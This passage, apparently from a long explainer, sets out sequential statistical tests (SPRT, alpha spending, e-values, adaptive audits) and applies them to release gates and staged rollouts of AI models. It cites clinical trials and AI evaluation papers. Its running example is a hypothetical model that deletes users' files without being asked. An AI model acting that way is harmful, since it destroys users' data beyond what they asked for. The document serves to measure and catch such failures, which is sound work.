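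Overshoot does not always work in the developer's favour. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's bounds guarantee neither error rate, only that the false-alarm rate is at most α/(1 − β), the miss rate is at most β/(1 − α), and their sum is at most α + β. In the example, this allows a miss rate of up to 1.05%. The excess is trivial here, but a developer that has promised a strict ceiling can remove it by using 1/α and β as the bounds on the ratio. This guarantees both rates and raises the number of clean tasks needed from 224 to only 226.

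These stricter bounds waste some evidence, and Fischer and Ramdas found a way to recover part of it. They cap the likelihood ratio at the upper bound, since anything beyond it has no effect on the decision. Capping lowers the ratio's expected value under the null hypothesis, so they can multiply each new factor by a number slightly above 1 and keep the error guarantee. The resulting test never stops later than the one with the stricter bounds. In all their simulations, it also needed fewer observations on average than Wald's original version. The proof treats the ratio as an e-value, a more general measure of evidence that doesn't require two exact hypotheses.

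### Failure rates in between, and very long runs

Real models do not have failure rates of exactly 1% or 3%. The test still works well for rates outside this range. A model that deletes files in 0.5% of tasks passes more often than one at 1%, and usually sooner. The test is slowest when the rate is between 1% and 3%, where the evidence does not clearly support either hypothesis. The table applies Wald's formulas, which ignore overshoot, to the example.

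| True deletion rate | Expected number of tasks | Chance that the developer holds the model back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 306 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 453 | 5% |
| 1.8% | about 610 | about 60% |
| 3% | 221 | 99% |
| 5% | 84 | over 99.9% |

At a deletion rate of about 1.8%, deletions and clean tasks balance out, and the total drifts at random until it hits a bound. The SPRT still needs fewer tasks on average than the 756 of the fixed-size test. But the Encyclopedia of Mathematics says that the SPRT can need more observations on average than the fixed-size test at such intermediate rates. This happens in the example if the developer tightens both error rates to 0.1%. At the same deletion rate, the SPRT then needs about 2,130 tasks on average, against about 1,740 for a fixed-size test.

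Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss therefore asked which test has the smallest expected length at the worst possible rate. In a 1976 paper, Gary Lorden proposed running two one-sided SPRTs at once, with a third rate between the original two, such as 1.8%. One test stops when the results fit the middle rate much better than the safe rate, and the developer then holds the model back. The other stops when the results fit the middle rate much better than the dangerous rate, and the model passes. With a well-chosen middle rate, this procedure comes close to the best possible as the error rates become small.

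Individual runs vary a lot in length around the average. At a true rate of 1.8%, roughly a fifth of runs would still be undecided after 1,000 tasks. The gate ends such runs at its maximum sample size, so the developer has to decide in advance what happens to a model that is still between the bounds at that point.

If the developer holds back every undecided model, truncation cannot raise the miss rate, because a model that passes the truncated test would also have passed the full one. Truncation does cause more false alarms. In the example, a cap of 785 tasks would raise the false-alarm rate to about 12%, but a cap of 1,500 would leave it at about 4%. In most cases the higher cap makes little difference to the length of the test, because the typical test ends long before reaching it. Letting undecided models through would reduce false alarms but increase misses, and the developer could no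 longer rely on the 1% miss rate.

### Unknown rates and dependent trials

The SPRT needs a probability for every result under both hypotheses. These are easy to specify if the gate has absolute thresholds, as in the example. If the standard is "no worse than the previous model", the previous model's rate is also unknown, so the likelihood ratio has no single value. The developer could insert an estimate, but the error rates would hold only if the estimate were right. Comparisons usually need a test that controls the error for every rate the previous model might have.

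Dependent trials are more dangerous because the formulas look the same as they do for independent ones. The inequalities behind the bounds still hold if the developer calculates the likelihood ratio from the correct joint probabilities, but few developers know how their trials depend on each other. The formulas for the expected sample size fail even with the correct probabilities.

Suppose the developer runs each task five times and counts every run as a separate trial, but all five runs of a task always end the same way. Then 45 clean tasks produce 225 clean runs, enough for a pass. A model that deletes files in 3% of tasks gets through 45 tasks cleanly 25% of the time, so the miss rate is at least 25% instead of 1%. One bad task among the first 25 is enough to hold a model back, because its five deletions add 5.5 to the total. This alone produces false alarms for 22% of safe models. The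 problem is worse than in a large fixed-size test because the SPRT checks the results frequently and stops as soon as the apparent evidence is strong enough.

### Sequential testing on AI benchmarks

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues at IBM Research applied sequential testing to AI benchmarks. Their method tests in batches and uses the bounds that Pocock devised for a planned number of looks in clinical trials, rather than an SPRT. They took existing results for 206 vision-language models (which process both images and text) and calculated when each evaluation could have stopped.

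The number of examples they saved depended on the precision they wanted. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points either way saved 80% of the examples. A margin of 2 points saved about 70%, and a margin of 1.5 points saved about half. Another rule, which stopped when further examples hardly improved the precision, saved 44%.

They also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the sequential test usually saved at least 60% of the work. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. The sequential test separated 76% of the pairs with 95% confidence, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. The gap is partly due to the sequential test's higher limit of 14,400 examples, which it used in full only when a pair was hard to separate.

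One of their case studies resembles a release decision. A new model replaces the current one only if it is at least 2 points better, and testing stops once an improvement of that size is either established or unlikely. Over 100 random pairs, the test used 63% of the examples on average.

The benchmarks measure capability, for which an average score over many examples is informative. For a rare safety failure, the batches would have to be much larger, because the method relies on a normal approximation that works poorly for very small counts. Arviv and colleagues write that users may in principle stop for any reason without losing the guarantees, but with Pocock's bounds this is true only at looks the user planned in advance.

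### Comparing robot policies

Roboticists have a stronger reason to stop early, since someone has to reset the scene after every trial. They often run only 10 to 60 trials per setting. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for comparing two policies, the programs that control a robot. An ordinary SPRT can't be used because neither policy's success rate is known. STEP's null hypothesis is that the new policy is no better than the old one, so a type I error means wrongly declaring an improvement.

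The evaluator first chooses the type I error rate and a maximum number of trials. Before the trials begin, a computer works out which combinations of successes should end the test at each stage. It makes the stopping regions as large as possible while keeping the type I error within the allowed limit for a fine grid of cases in which the two policies are equally good. In the experiments, this limit grew by the same amount with each trial. The final version of the study reports up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods.

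In a preprint, Snyder and colleagues describe a towel-folding experiment in which the old policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the new one in 92%. STEP would have reached a decision after 21 trials of each policy with a maximum of 200, and after 23 with a maximum of 500, so raising the maximum would have added little testing. An SPRT set up with both success rates known in advance would have needed 17.

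Smaller differences were much harder to establish. When a robot had to put a carrot on a plate, two policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and none of the sequential methods reached a decision. The researchers estimated that if those were the true rates, the trial limit would have to be about 500 to get a reliable answer. The lack of a decision is not evidence that the two policies are equally good.

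*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, N-SCORE, which replaces the yes-or-no outcome with a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed. N-SCORE starts with an evidence value of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies this value by 1 + ξ(new score − old score), where ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier results only. The test declares an improvement when the value reaches 1/α. If the new policy is no better, the value is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches this threshold is at most α.

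The researchers replayed ten comparisons from an earlier robot study, five in simulation and five on hardware.

| Method | Simulated trials | Hardware trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure only | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

N-SCORE could not decide two of the ten comparisons within the available trials. Most of its advantage came from the richer scores. On artificial success-or-failure data, it needed more trials than STEP, averaging about 118 against 95. Snyder and colleagues explain that tests like N-SCORE leave part of their error budget unused. Both methods assume that trials are independent and that conditions don't change.

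Developers could grade safety tests in the same way, for example by recording how many files a model deleted and how important they were. But N-SCORE compares average scores, so a new version could score better by making fewer small mistakes, even if it destroys important data more often than the old one.

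## Scheduled looks during a staged rollout: interim analyses and alpha spending

Checking the results after every task is practical when a computer runs the tasks, but much harder when the evidence comes from users, because someone has to collect and review their reports first. Clinical trials have the same difficulty, since patients join over months or years and the people who monitor a trial typically meet once or twice a year. Trial statisticians therefore use group sequential designs, which allow a small number of planned looks at the data. Each look before the last is called an interim analysis. As in the SPRT, the evidence required at every look has to be stronger than in a single test.

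### Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries

The null hypothesis in most trials is that the treatment makes no difference. The analyst measures the evidence against it with a z-score, which is the observed difference between the two groups divided by the typical size of its random error. A single two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if the z-score is at least 1.96 in either direction. The table shows two ways of keeping the overall error rate at 5% over five equally spaced looks, with boundaries taken from the University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023).

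| Look | Pocock boundary | Equivalent p-value | O'Brien–Fleming boundary | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 3.23 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 1.6% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Pocock's method, from 1977, uses the same stricter threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's, from 1979, sets the threshold at 4.56 divided by the square root of the look's number, so it falls with each look. If the analyst adds up the results instead of standardising them, this falling threshold means that the total lead of one treatment over the other has to reach the same level at every look.

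Pocock's boundaries give a trial a better chance of stopping early when the effect is large, but they make the final test stricter, which a trial can offset only by recruiting more patients. In one of the lecture's examples, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect needs 165 patients per group with no interim looks. Four looks raise this to 168 with O'Brien–Fleming-type boundaries and to 195 with Pocock-type boundaries. A trial that runs to the end and gets p = 0.03 fails by Pocock's rule, although it would have succeeded with no interim looks. Many clinicians find this hard to accept, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*. Pocock himself recommends against his procedure, according to the lecture.

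O'Brien–Fleming boundaries are the usual choice in drug development. *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025) explains that early data give little basis for weighing benefits against risks, so it makes sense to stop early only for a large effect. A third method, Haybittle–Peto, is simpler still. It requires p below 0.001 at every interim look and uses almost the ordinary threshold at the end. However, the required z-score drops sharply at the final look, which can lead to odd decisions. A trial with a z-score of 3.0 at the fourth look would have to continue, and could then succeed at the fifth with 2.1, even though the evidence had weakened.

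### Lan and DeMets's spending functions

The boundaries in the table assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks, but in practice meetings get delayed. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, Slud and Wei proposed specifying how much type I error a trial may use up by each look. Lan and DeMets (1983) then made this amount a function of the information fraction t, the share of the planned information collected so far. In most trials, t is the number of patients with results divided by the number planned, but in a survival trial it is the number of deaths divided by the number expected.

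An alpha spending function α\*(t) gives the cumulative error allowed by time t. It starts at 0 and ends at α. The two best-known functions are

O'Brien–Fleming type: α\*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Pocock type: α\*(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2. For α = 5%, z is 1.96.

| Share of information | Cumulative error, O'Brien–Fleming type | Cumulative error, Pocock type |
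|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.01% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

These figures are for a one-sided test, which suits a release gate because only one direction counts as a pass. For a two-sided test, *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) gives a version of the first formula that splits α between the two directions. This version spends even less by the first quarter, about 0.0015%.

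To get a boundary from the function, the analyst looks up the total error allowed so far and subtracts what earlier looks have used. The analyst then sets the boundary so that the probability of an ineffective treatment first crossing at this look equals the remainder. The lecture works through a trial with 200 expected deaths and a one-sided error of 2.5%. The first look comes after 58 deaths, when t is 0.29 and the function allows only 0.003%, so the boundary is 4.00. The boundary is 2.81 at the second look, after 110 deaths, and 1.97 at the end.

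A team does not have to fix the number or timing of looks in advance, but it must not base them on the results. A team that adds a look because the latest figures seem promising needs a different kind of test.

### Stopping for futility

A trial can also stop because it is unlikely to succeed. One approach is to calculate conditional power, the probability of a significant result at the end given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Investigators commonly consider stopping when this falls below 10% or 20%.

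Stopping for futility cannot raise the type I error, because it only removes chances to declare success. It raises the type II error, since some of the abandoned treatments would have succeeded, but the increase is limited. If a trial would have a type II error of 10% without futility stops, and it stops whenever conditional power under the originally expected effect falls to 20% or below, its type II error is at most 0.10/(1 − 0.20) = 12.5%, however often the analyst checks.

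Beta spending handles the same problem with a second spending function, for the type II error. *A gentle introduction to group sequential design* describes a trial of a depression drug that used O'Brien–Fleming-type functions for both errors. The trial was designed with a type II error of 17%. The interim look was planned for the halfway point and could use 5.2 percentage points of that error. Only 44% of the planned data were available at the look, so the function reduced the amount to 3.9 points. The drug was doing slightly worse than the control. Its one-sided p-value of 0.77 was above the futility limit of 0.59, and the trial stopped.

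The choice of spending function can decide whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, as if it had used different designs. The trial would have continued at both interim looks with O'Brien–Fleming spending and 702 patients, but would have stopped for futility at the second look with Pocock spending and 838 patients, although the estimated effect was almost the same.

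Futility rules can be binding or non-binding. A binding rule requires the trial to stop, so the designers can relax the success boundary slightly, because the rule will already have stopped some trials of ineffective treatments that would later have crossed that boundary by chance. If the trial continues anyway, the type I error exceeds its limit. With a non-binding rule, the designers calculate the success boundary as if the futility boundary did not exist, so the type I error stays within its limit whether or not anyone follows the rule. *Group sequential designs for negative binomial outcomes* (2017) explains that the non-binding design may need a larger maximum sample to keep its type II error on target. Regulators generally expect the non-binding calculation in trials for drug approval.

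Overriding a futility rule can be reasonable. By May 2001, the board monitoring two large hormone therapy trials in the Women's Health Initiative was convinced that neither would show a benefit for heart disease. The board let them continue because doctors already prescribed the therapy widely and only unequivocal results would change that. In July 2002, one of the treatments was halted because its harms, including more breast cancer and heart disease, outweighed its benefits.

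### Independent monitoring committees

Clinical trials try to keep interim results from the people running them. A data and safety monitoring board, usually three to nine outside experts including at least one statistician, sees the results by treatment group and recommends whether to continue. The sponsor makes the final decision but almost always follows the recommendation. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) advises that only the board and its statistician should see interim results, and that the board should treat statistical boundaries as guidelines to weigh with everything else it knows.

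The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors were so confident in the drugs that the investigators proposed testing only for benefit, at the 5% level. The trial's safety monitoring board asked for a 2.5% level instead and added an equally strict boundary for harm.

The board had also chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs. In September 1988, it saw 19 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests in one group and 3 in the other. This difference would have crossed the new harm boundary, which was not yet in force, but the board decided to continue the trial regardless of which group was on placebo. By April 1989, the count was 35 to 13 and had crossed the boundary. The members learned only then that the 35 were in the drug group, and they stopped the use of two of the three drugs.

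For the follow-up trial of the third drug, the board allowed a 5% error rate for harm and 2.5% for benefit, which made the harm boundary easier to cross. That trial ended after 15 deaths or cardiac arrests on the drug and 3 on placebo in the first two weeks of treatment. The University of Washington lecturers conclude that boards should not be blinded. They add that asymmetric boundaries can make sense because harm can never be ruled out beforehand.

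AI developers' frameworks keep the release decision inside the company, so a rollout has no independent monitoring board by default. A developer could copy part of that arrangement by giving the interim results to people who do not report to the product team and publishing the stopping boundaries in advance.

### Early stopping and exaggerated effects

A stopping boundary controls how often a trial reaches the wrong decision, but it does not make the measured effect accurate. Trials that stop early tend to overestimate the effect, because they stop when the results look unusually good, and such results are often partly due to luck.

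Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 that did not, across the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, a stopped trial would typically show a cut of about 43%. The large discrepancies occurred when the stopped trials had fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. After adjusting for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the discrepancy.

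Several statisticians rejected this analysis in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), a set of letters to the medical journal *JAMA*. Scott Berry and two co-authors objected that the comparison sorted trials by their own results. Trials with large effects stop early and those with smaller effects continue, so the two groups would differ even if early stopping caused no problem. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that an average over all trials, stopped and completed, has no meaningful bias, and that leaving out the stopped trials would create bias. Susan Ellenberg and two colleagues accepted that stopped trials tend to overestimate benefits, but argued that statisticians can correct the estimate. They saw serious ethical problems in continuing to give patients an inferior treatment just to measure more precisely how much worse it is.

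Bassler's group replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when they compared the stopped trials with all trials together. They agreed that correcting the estimates would help but pointed out that trial reports seldom did so.

Simulations avoid the dispute over the comparison group because the true effect is known. *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* (Liu and Garrison, 2022) simulated a million trials with one interim look and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary. Trials that stopped early had a median of only 72 events and showed a median risk reduction of 55%, when the median true reduction was 39%. Keeping the typical overestimate below five percentage points took about 250 events, whether or not a trial stopped early. The direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size. Fewer than 1% of the stopped trials involved a harmful treatment, though that figure depends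 on the simulation's assumption that only about 5% of treatments are harmful.

The two sides largely describe different averages. Walter, Guyatt and colleagues (2019), in *Randomised trials with provision for early stopping for benefit (or harm)*, calculated that the overall bias from having a stopping rule is usually less than 10% of the true benefit, because trials that run to completion slightly underestimate that benefit. The overestimate is concentrated in the trials that stop early, especially if stopping was unlikely. A developer that releases one model early is like a reader with one stopped trial. It can rely on the error rate of its stopping rule, but it should expect the model's true failure rate to be higher than the test showed. It should also not use the uncorrected test result as the baseline for the next version.

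### A rollout to 1%, 5%, 25% and 100% of users

Firms can already apply spending functions to live products. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* uses both of Lan and DeMets's functions in online experiments and defines the information fraction as the share of planned participants enrolled so far.

Suppose a developer gives the file-deleting model to 1% of users, then 5%, then 25%. These are three phases of one limited release, and the gate is the step to general release at 100%. In each phase, the developer reviews 5,000 sessions from randomly chosen users. A model is dangerous if it deletes files without being asked in at least 1 session in 1,000, and safe enough if it does so in at most 1 in 5,000. The null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, so alpha is the probability of a miss, which means passing a dangerous model. The developer limits alpha to 5% across the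 three phases combined.

Information depends on the number of sessions reviewed and not on the number of users. The three looks therefore come at one third, two thirds and all of the planned information. By then, the O'Brien–Fleming-type function allows cumulative miss probabilities of 0.07%, 1.6% and 5%. The developer converts these into limits on the number of deletions:

1. A model at the dangerous threshold makes five deletions per phase on average. It gets through the first phase with none 0.7% of the time, which is more than 0.07%, so no result in the first phase is good enough for general release.
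2. Such a model makes ten deletions on average in the first two phases. It makes three or fewer 1.0% of the time and four or fewer 2.9% of the time, so the limit is three.
3. About 4.0% of the budget remains for the last look. A limit of eight deletions in total uses 3.1%, and a limit of nine would use 6.2%, so the limit is eight.

The total miss rate is 4.1%. Part of the budget remains unspent because deletions come in whole numbers.

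The developer also needs a boundary for halting. It accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm and spends most of it on the first look, because a halt at that point protects the most people. A safe model makes one deletion per phase on average and reaches three in the first phase 8% of the time. The full rule is as follows:

| End of phase | Sessions reviewed so far | Release to everyone if total deletions are | Halt if total deletions are | Otherwise |
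|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of users | 5,000 | – | 3 or more | Expand to 5% |
| 5% of users | 10,000 | 3 or fewer | 6 or more | Expand to 25% |
| 25% of users | 15,000 | 8 or fewer | 9 or more | – |

It is much easier to halt the rollout than to release early. Three deletions are enough to stop the rollout after the first phase, but completing it early takes more than 5,000 clean sessions.

Under this rule, the developer has an 88% chance of halting a dangerous model at 1% of users and a 96% chance of halting it by the end of the 5% phase. The dangerous model has a 2.0% chance of reaching everyone. A safe model reaches everyone 91% of the time, usually without needing the 25% phase.

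The null hypothesis is that the system is dangerous, so a halt for harm works like a futility stop in a clinical trial. It can only lower the miss rate, here from 4.1% to 2.0%. The developer calculated the release limits as if there were no early halts (a "non-binding" design in statistics), so a team that overrides the first two halts still keeps its 5% ceiling on misses.

A Pocock-type function would set the release limits at zero, four and seven deletions. A safe model has a 37% chance of making no deletions in the first phase, in which case it would go straight from 1% of users to everyone. This saves time, but the decision would rest on a single phase with a small group of users.

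The results of models released early will look too good, as happens in clinical trials stopped early. A safe model that passes after the second phase has made 1.5 deletions on average, compared with the 2 expected from its true rate. A dangerous model that passes at that point has made at most 3, compared with an expected 10.

### Where a rollout differs from a trial

Exposure grows at every stage of a rollout. A trial that stops early for benefit stops enrolling patients, but a rollout that ends early for the same reason goes from 5% of users to all of them at once. The spending function also gives every miss the same weight and leaves out the harm done before a halt. Suppose the product has ten million users with one session each per phase, and a dangerous model deletes files in about 100 sessions in the 1% phase, 500 in the 5% phase, 2,500 in the 25% phase and 10,000 in the first round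 of general release. Weighting these figures by the model's chance of reaching each phase gives an average of about 440 under the full rule. If the team ignored the first two halts, the miss rate would only double, but the average would rise about eightfold, to about 3,500.

A cautious developer could keep the 25% phase even for a model that has passed early. This would delay safe models, but it can't raise the miss rate if the only change the extra phase can make is to halt the rollout.

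The calculation assumes that the model's failure rate is the same in every phase, but users can differ between phases. Suppose the users in the first two phases are experienced programmers who volunteered and give careful instructions. If a dangerous model deletes files in only 1 in 4,000 of their sessions, the chance of a halt after the first phase falls from 88% to 13%. The model then passes after the second phase 73% of the time, although the rule was designed to let through at most 5% of such models.

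Randomly choosing the users for each phase prevents this. If the first users have to be volunteers, the developer can count their deletions towards a halt but leave their clean sessions out of the evidence for release. Random selection does not help with people who change their behaviour later, such as attackers who become interested only once a model is widely available.

**Harm can appear late.** Users may not notice a missing file for weeks. If they have noticed only half the deletions by each look, the chance of halting a dangerous model after the first phase falls to 46%, and the chance of releasing it after the second phase rises to 25%.

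Trials have made mistakes for similar reasons. LUME-Lung 2, a lung cancer trial, stopped for futility when its conditional power was about 10%, but its final results showed a significant benefit. The interim analysis used investigators' judgements of disease progression, while the final analysis used central review and included further follow-up. In a rollout, late data are more likely to make the model look worse, because a session with an unreported deletion counts as clean. The developer can partly correct for this by waiting to count a session as clean until the user has had enough time to notice a loss, while counting every reported deletion immediately. This makes each phase longer and still misses harms that appear after the waiting period.

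## Testing and monitoring without a fixed schedule

Alpha spending lets a team change when it looks at the data, as long as the results don't influence the timing. In practice they often do, such as when a team runs more tasks because the first results were promising but inconclusive, or when an outside group asks to continue the test. Anytime-valid tests keep their error guarantee in these cases too, and they don't require the team to set the number of looks or a maximum sample size in advance.

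### Betting against the null hypothesis

The file-deletion gate can be run as a series of bets, with its original thresholds of 10% for dangerous and 2% for safe enough, and with "dangerous" as the null hypothesis. The developer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each task before running it. If the model deletes files in exactly 10% of tasks, fair odds on a clean task (one with no deletion) pay 1/0.9, or about $1.11, for each dollar staked. The developer always stakes 80% of its money on a clean task and keeps the other 20%. A clean task then multiplies the money by 0.2 + 0.8/0.9 = 1.089, and a deletion multiplies it by 0.2.

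On average, the developer breaks even at a true rate of 10%, because 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, and loses money at any higher rate. A large sum of money is therefore evidence that the model is not dangerous. This sum is an e-value, which *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

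The developer releases the model once the e-value reaches 1/α, where α is the tolerated probability of a miss. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20, and 36 clean tasks in a row are enough to reach it. Each deletion adds about 19 to the number of clean tasks needed.

| Deletions so far | Tasks needed by a 5% test with one planned look | Tasks needed for an e-value of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 36 |
| 1 | 46 | 56 |
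| 2 | 61 | 75 |
| 3 | 76 | 95 |
| 4 | 89 | 115 |

A team that releases at the first pass in the middle column has the 11.5% miss rate calculated earlier. If the team uses the right-hand column instead, the miss rate is 4.7%, even if testing continues forever.

The size of the stake determines how quickly the money grows. A stake of 80% is the best choice if the true rate is 2%, and it makes the e-value equal to the reciprocal of the SPRT's likelihood ratio. A developer could instead stake everything on every task. It would reach $20 after 29 clean tasks, exactly as in the single-look test, but one deletion would permanently reduce its money to zero. Staking 80% takes seven more tasks, as the first row shows, but allows the developer to recover from a deletion. The developer may also vary the stake from task to task, as N-SCORE does, if it sets each stake before seeing the result.

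### Ville's inequality

A short proof shows that the developer can check the e-value as often as it likes. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, and the developer bets until its money reaches 1/α or it has bet on n tasks, whichever comes first.

1. The decision to place another bet depends only on earlier results, and no bet has a positive expected gain. The expected sum at the end is therefore at most the starting sum, 1.
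2. The money is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever the developer has reached its target. The expected sum at the end is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of reaching the target.
3. Together, these give (1/α) × P(reaching the target) ≤ 1, so the probability is at most α.

The limit is the same for every n, so it also holds for a test with no end. The French mathematician Jean Ville published this result in 1939. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), he called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital. The proof begins with the optional stopping theorem, which *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) paraphrases as the idea that no clever choice of when to quit makes a fair game favourable.

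The developer can therefore check the e-value after every task, pause for a week, add tasks or abandon the test. If it stops before the e-value reaches 20, it holds the model back, and holding it back cannot be a miss. But a team that releases at 15 because the deadline has come no longer has a 5% limit on the chance of a miss.

Different groups can also combine their evidence. Ramdas and Wang explain that successive e-values can be multiplied, even if the first result prompted the second experiment. Suppose the developer runs 25 clean tasks and reaches an e-value of 8.4. An outside group then runs 11 new clean tasks on the same model and gets 2.55. The product is about 21, which is enough for release. P-values are much harder to combine in this situation, since the second exists only because of the first.

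### Confidence sequences

A developer may want to know the failure rate as well as whether it is below 10%. It can place a separate series of bets against every possible rate and rule out each rate once the bets against it reach 20. The remaining rates form a 95% confidence sequence, a range that the developer updates after every task. The chance that this range *ever* excludes the true rate is at most 5%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval guarantees that limit only at one sample size planned in advance.

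A confidence sequence is wider than a fixed-sample confidence interval because it must hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. A 95% confidence sequence that gives equal weight to all possible failure rates has an upper limit of about 1%. Giving more weight to low rates would narrow the gap.

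In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) built confidence sequences for benchmark scores. They used earlier models' answers to predict which questions would be most informative about a new model. On some of their synthetic data sets, picking questions at random did better than the more elaborate selection rules.

### The price in sample size

An anytime-valid test usually needs a larger maximum sample than a planned test, although it often stops well before the maximum. In the example, the planned 89-task test holds back about 3% of models with a 2% deletion rate. The betting test would hold back 16% of them if the developer stopped it at 89 tasks. To get this false-alarm rate below 5%, the developer has to allow up to 135 tasks, but the test uses only about 58 on average for a safe model.

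In two published comparisons, a sequential test is less likely to detect a real effect than a planned test with the same number of observations, though in one of them it stops earlier on average. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) compares a planned design that needs 2,676 observations for 95% power (the probability of detecting a real effect) with an anytime-valid test that stops after 1,806 on average. If the analyst looks at the anytime-valid test only once, at 2,676 observations, its power is 73%. In an example from *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), a planned test of 100 observations detects an effect 91% of the time. After 100 observations, the usual sequential test has detected the effect only 79% of the time, even if the analyst knows the effect's true size in advance.

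Newer methods reduce the extra data needed for testing without a fixed schedule. According to *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026), existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the planned sample to match the power of a fixed test. The paper's method repeatedly predicts what the planned test will conclude, and it needs only about 2% more than the planned sample. In one comparison, the planned test had a power of 90%, the new method 91% and a standard e-value test 44%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that a team that commits to a maximum sample can also use a threshold below 1/α. A developer that runs its own automated tests and knows its testing budget therefore has little reason to use a test that sets no limit on the sample. Such a test is more useful if evidence comes from several groups or if nobody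 can say how much testing there will be.

### Letting the tester choose the cases

Testers who look for weaknesses choose each case based on the last result, so their failure count isn't a reliable estimate of the average failure rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a search can establish. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up some minimum share of use, such as 5%, and on which the system's average score is below a set standard.

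Their audit tests two null hypotheses at once. The first is that the system has no failure mode. The auditor bets against it by picking groups on which the system seems weak, and wins money when the system does badly on them. Rejecting this hypothesis wrongly is a false alarm. The second is that the auditor's search will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases. Rejecting it means the system passes, so rejecting it wrongly is closer to a miss.

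Zhou and colleagues proved that no anytime-valid test can do better than chance at passing a system before case m, because the auditor might still find the weakness on the last attempt. The auditor can fail the system at any time but can pass it only after using the full budget.

The simulations degraded a system's answers to chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and repeated each audit 100 times. The adaptive auditor retrained a small predictor of the system's accuracy after every answer and used it to choose the next question. It found the weakness far more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, which frequently passed the flawed systems. An auditor that knew the weak group in advance needed as few as 15 to 25 cases.

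The researchers also audited a program that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the standard of 83%. But its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories, and the auditor learned to concentrate on the least accurate ones.

For a release gate, failing such an audit is much more informative than passing it. A pass rules out failure modes only if the auditor would eventually have found any that existed. Zhou and colleagues therefore warn against claiming general robustness after a weak audit.

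### Judging agent runs and workflow outputs

The same methods can be used to decide whether to trust a single piece of work. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first published December 2025) monitors an AI agent during a task, using a second model that scores every step. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so a false alarm stops a good run. The evidence against it is a likelihood ratio, which is how likely the scores so far are in failed runs divided by how likely they are in successful ones.

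Because these likelihoods are not known exactly, the researchers estimate them from past runs. An estimated ratio is not guaranteed to be an e-value, so they replace Ville's threshold with one based on data. They record the highest value the ratio reached in each past successful run and choose a threshold that few of those runs crossed. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering data set, with a false-alarm limit of 40%.

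| Method | Good runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Scores, threshold from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Stopping bad runs early also saves computation. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy with 84% of the tokens.

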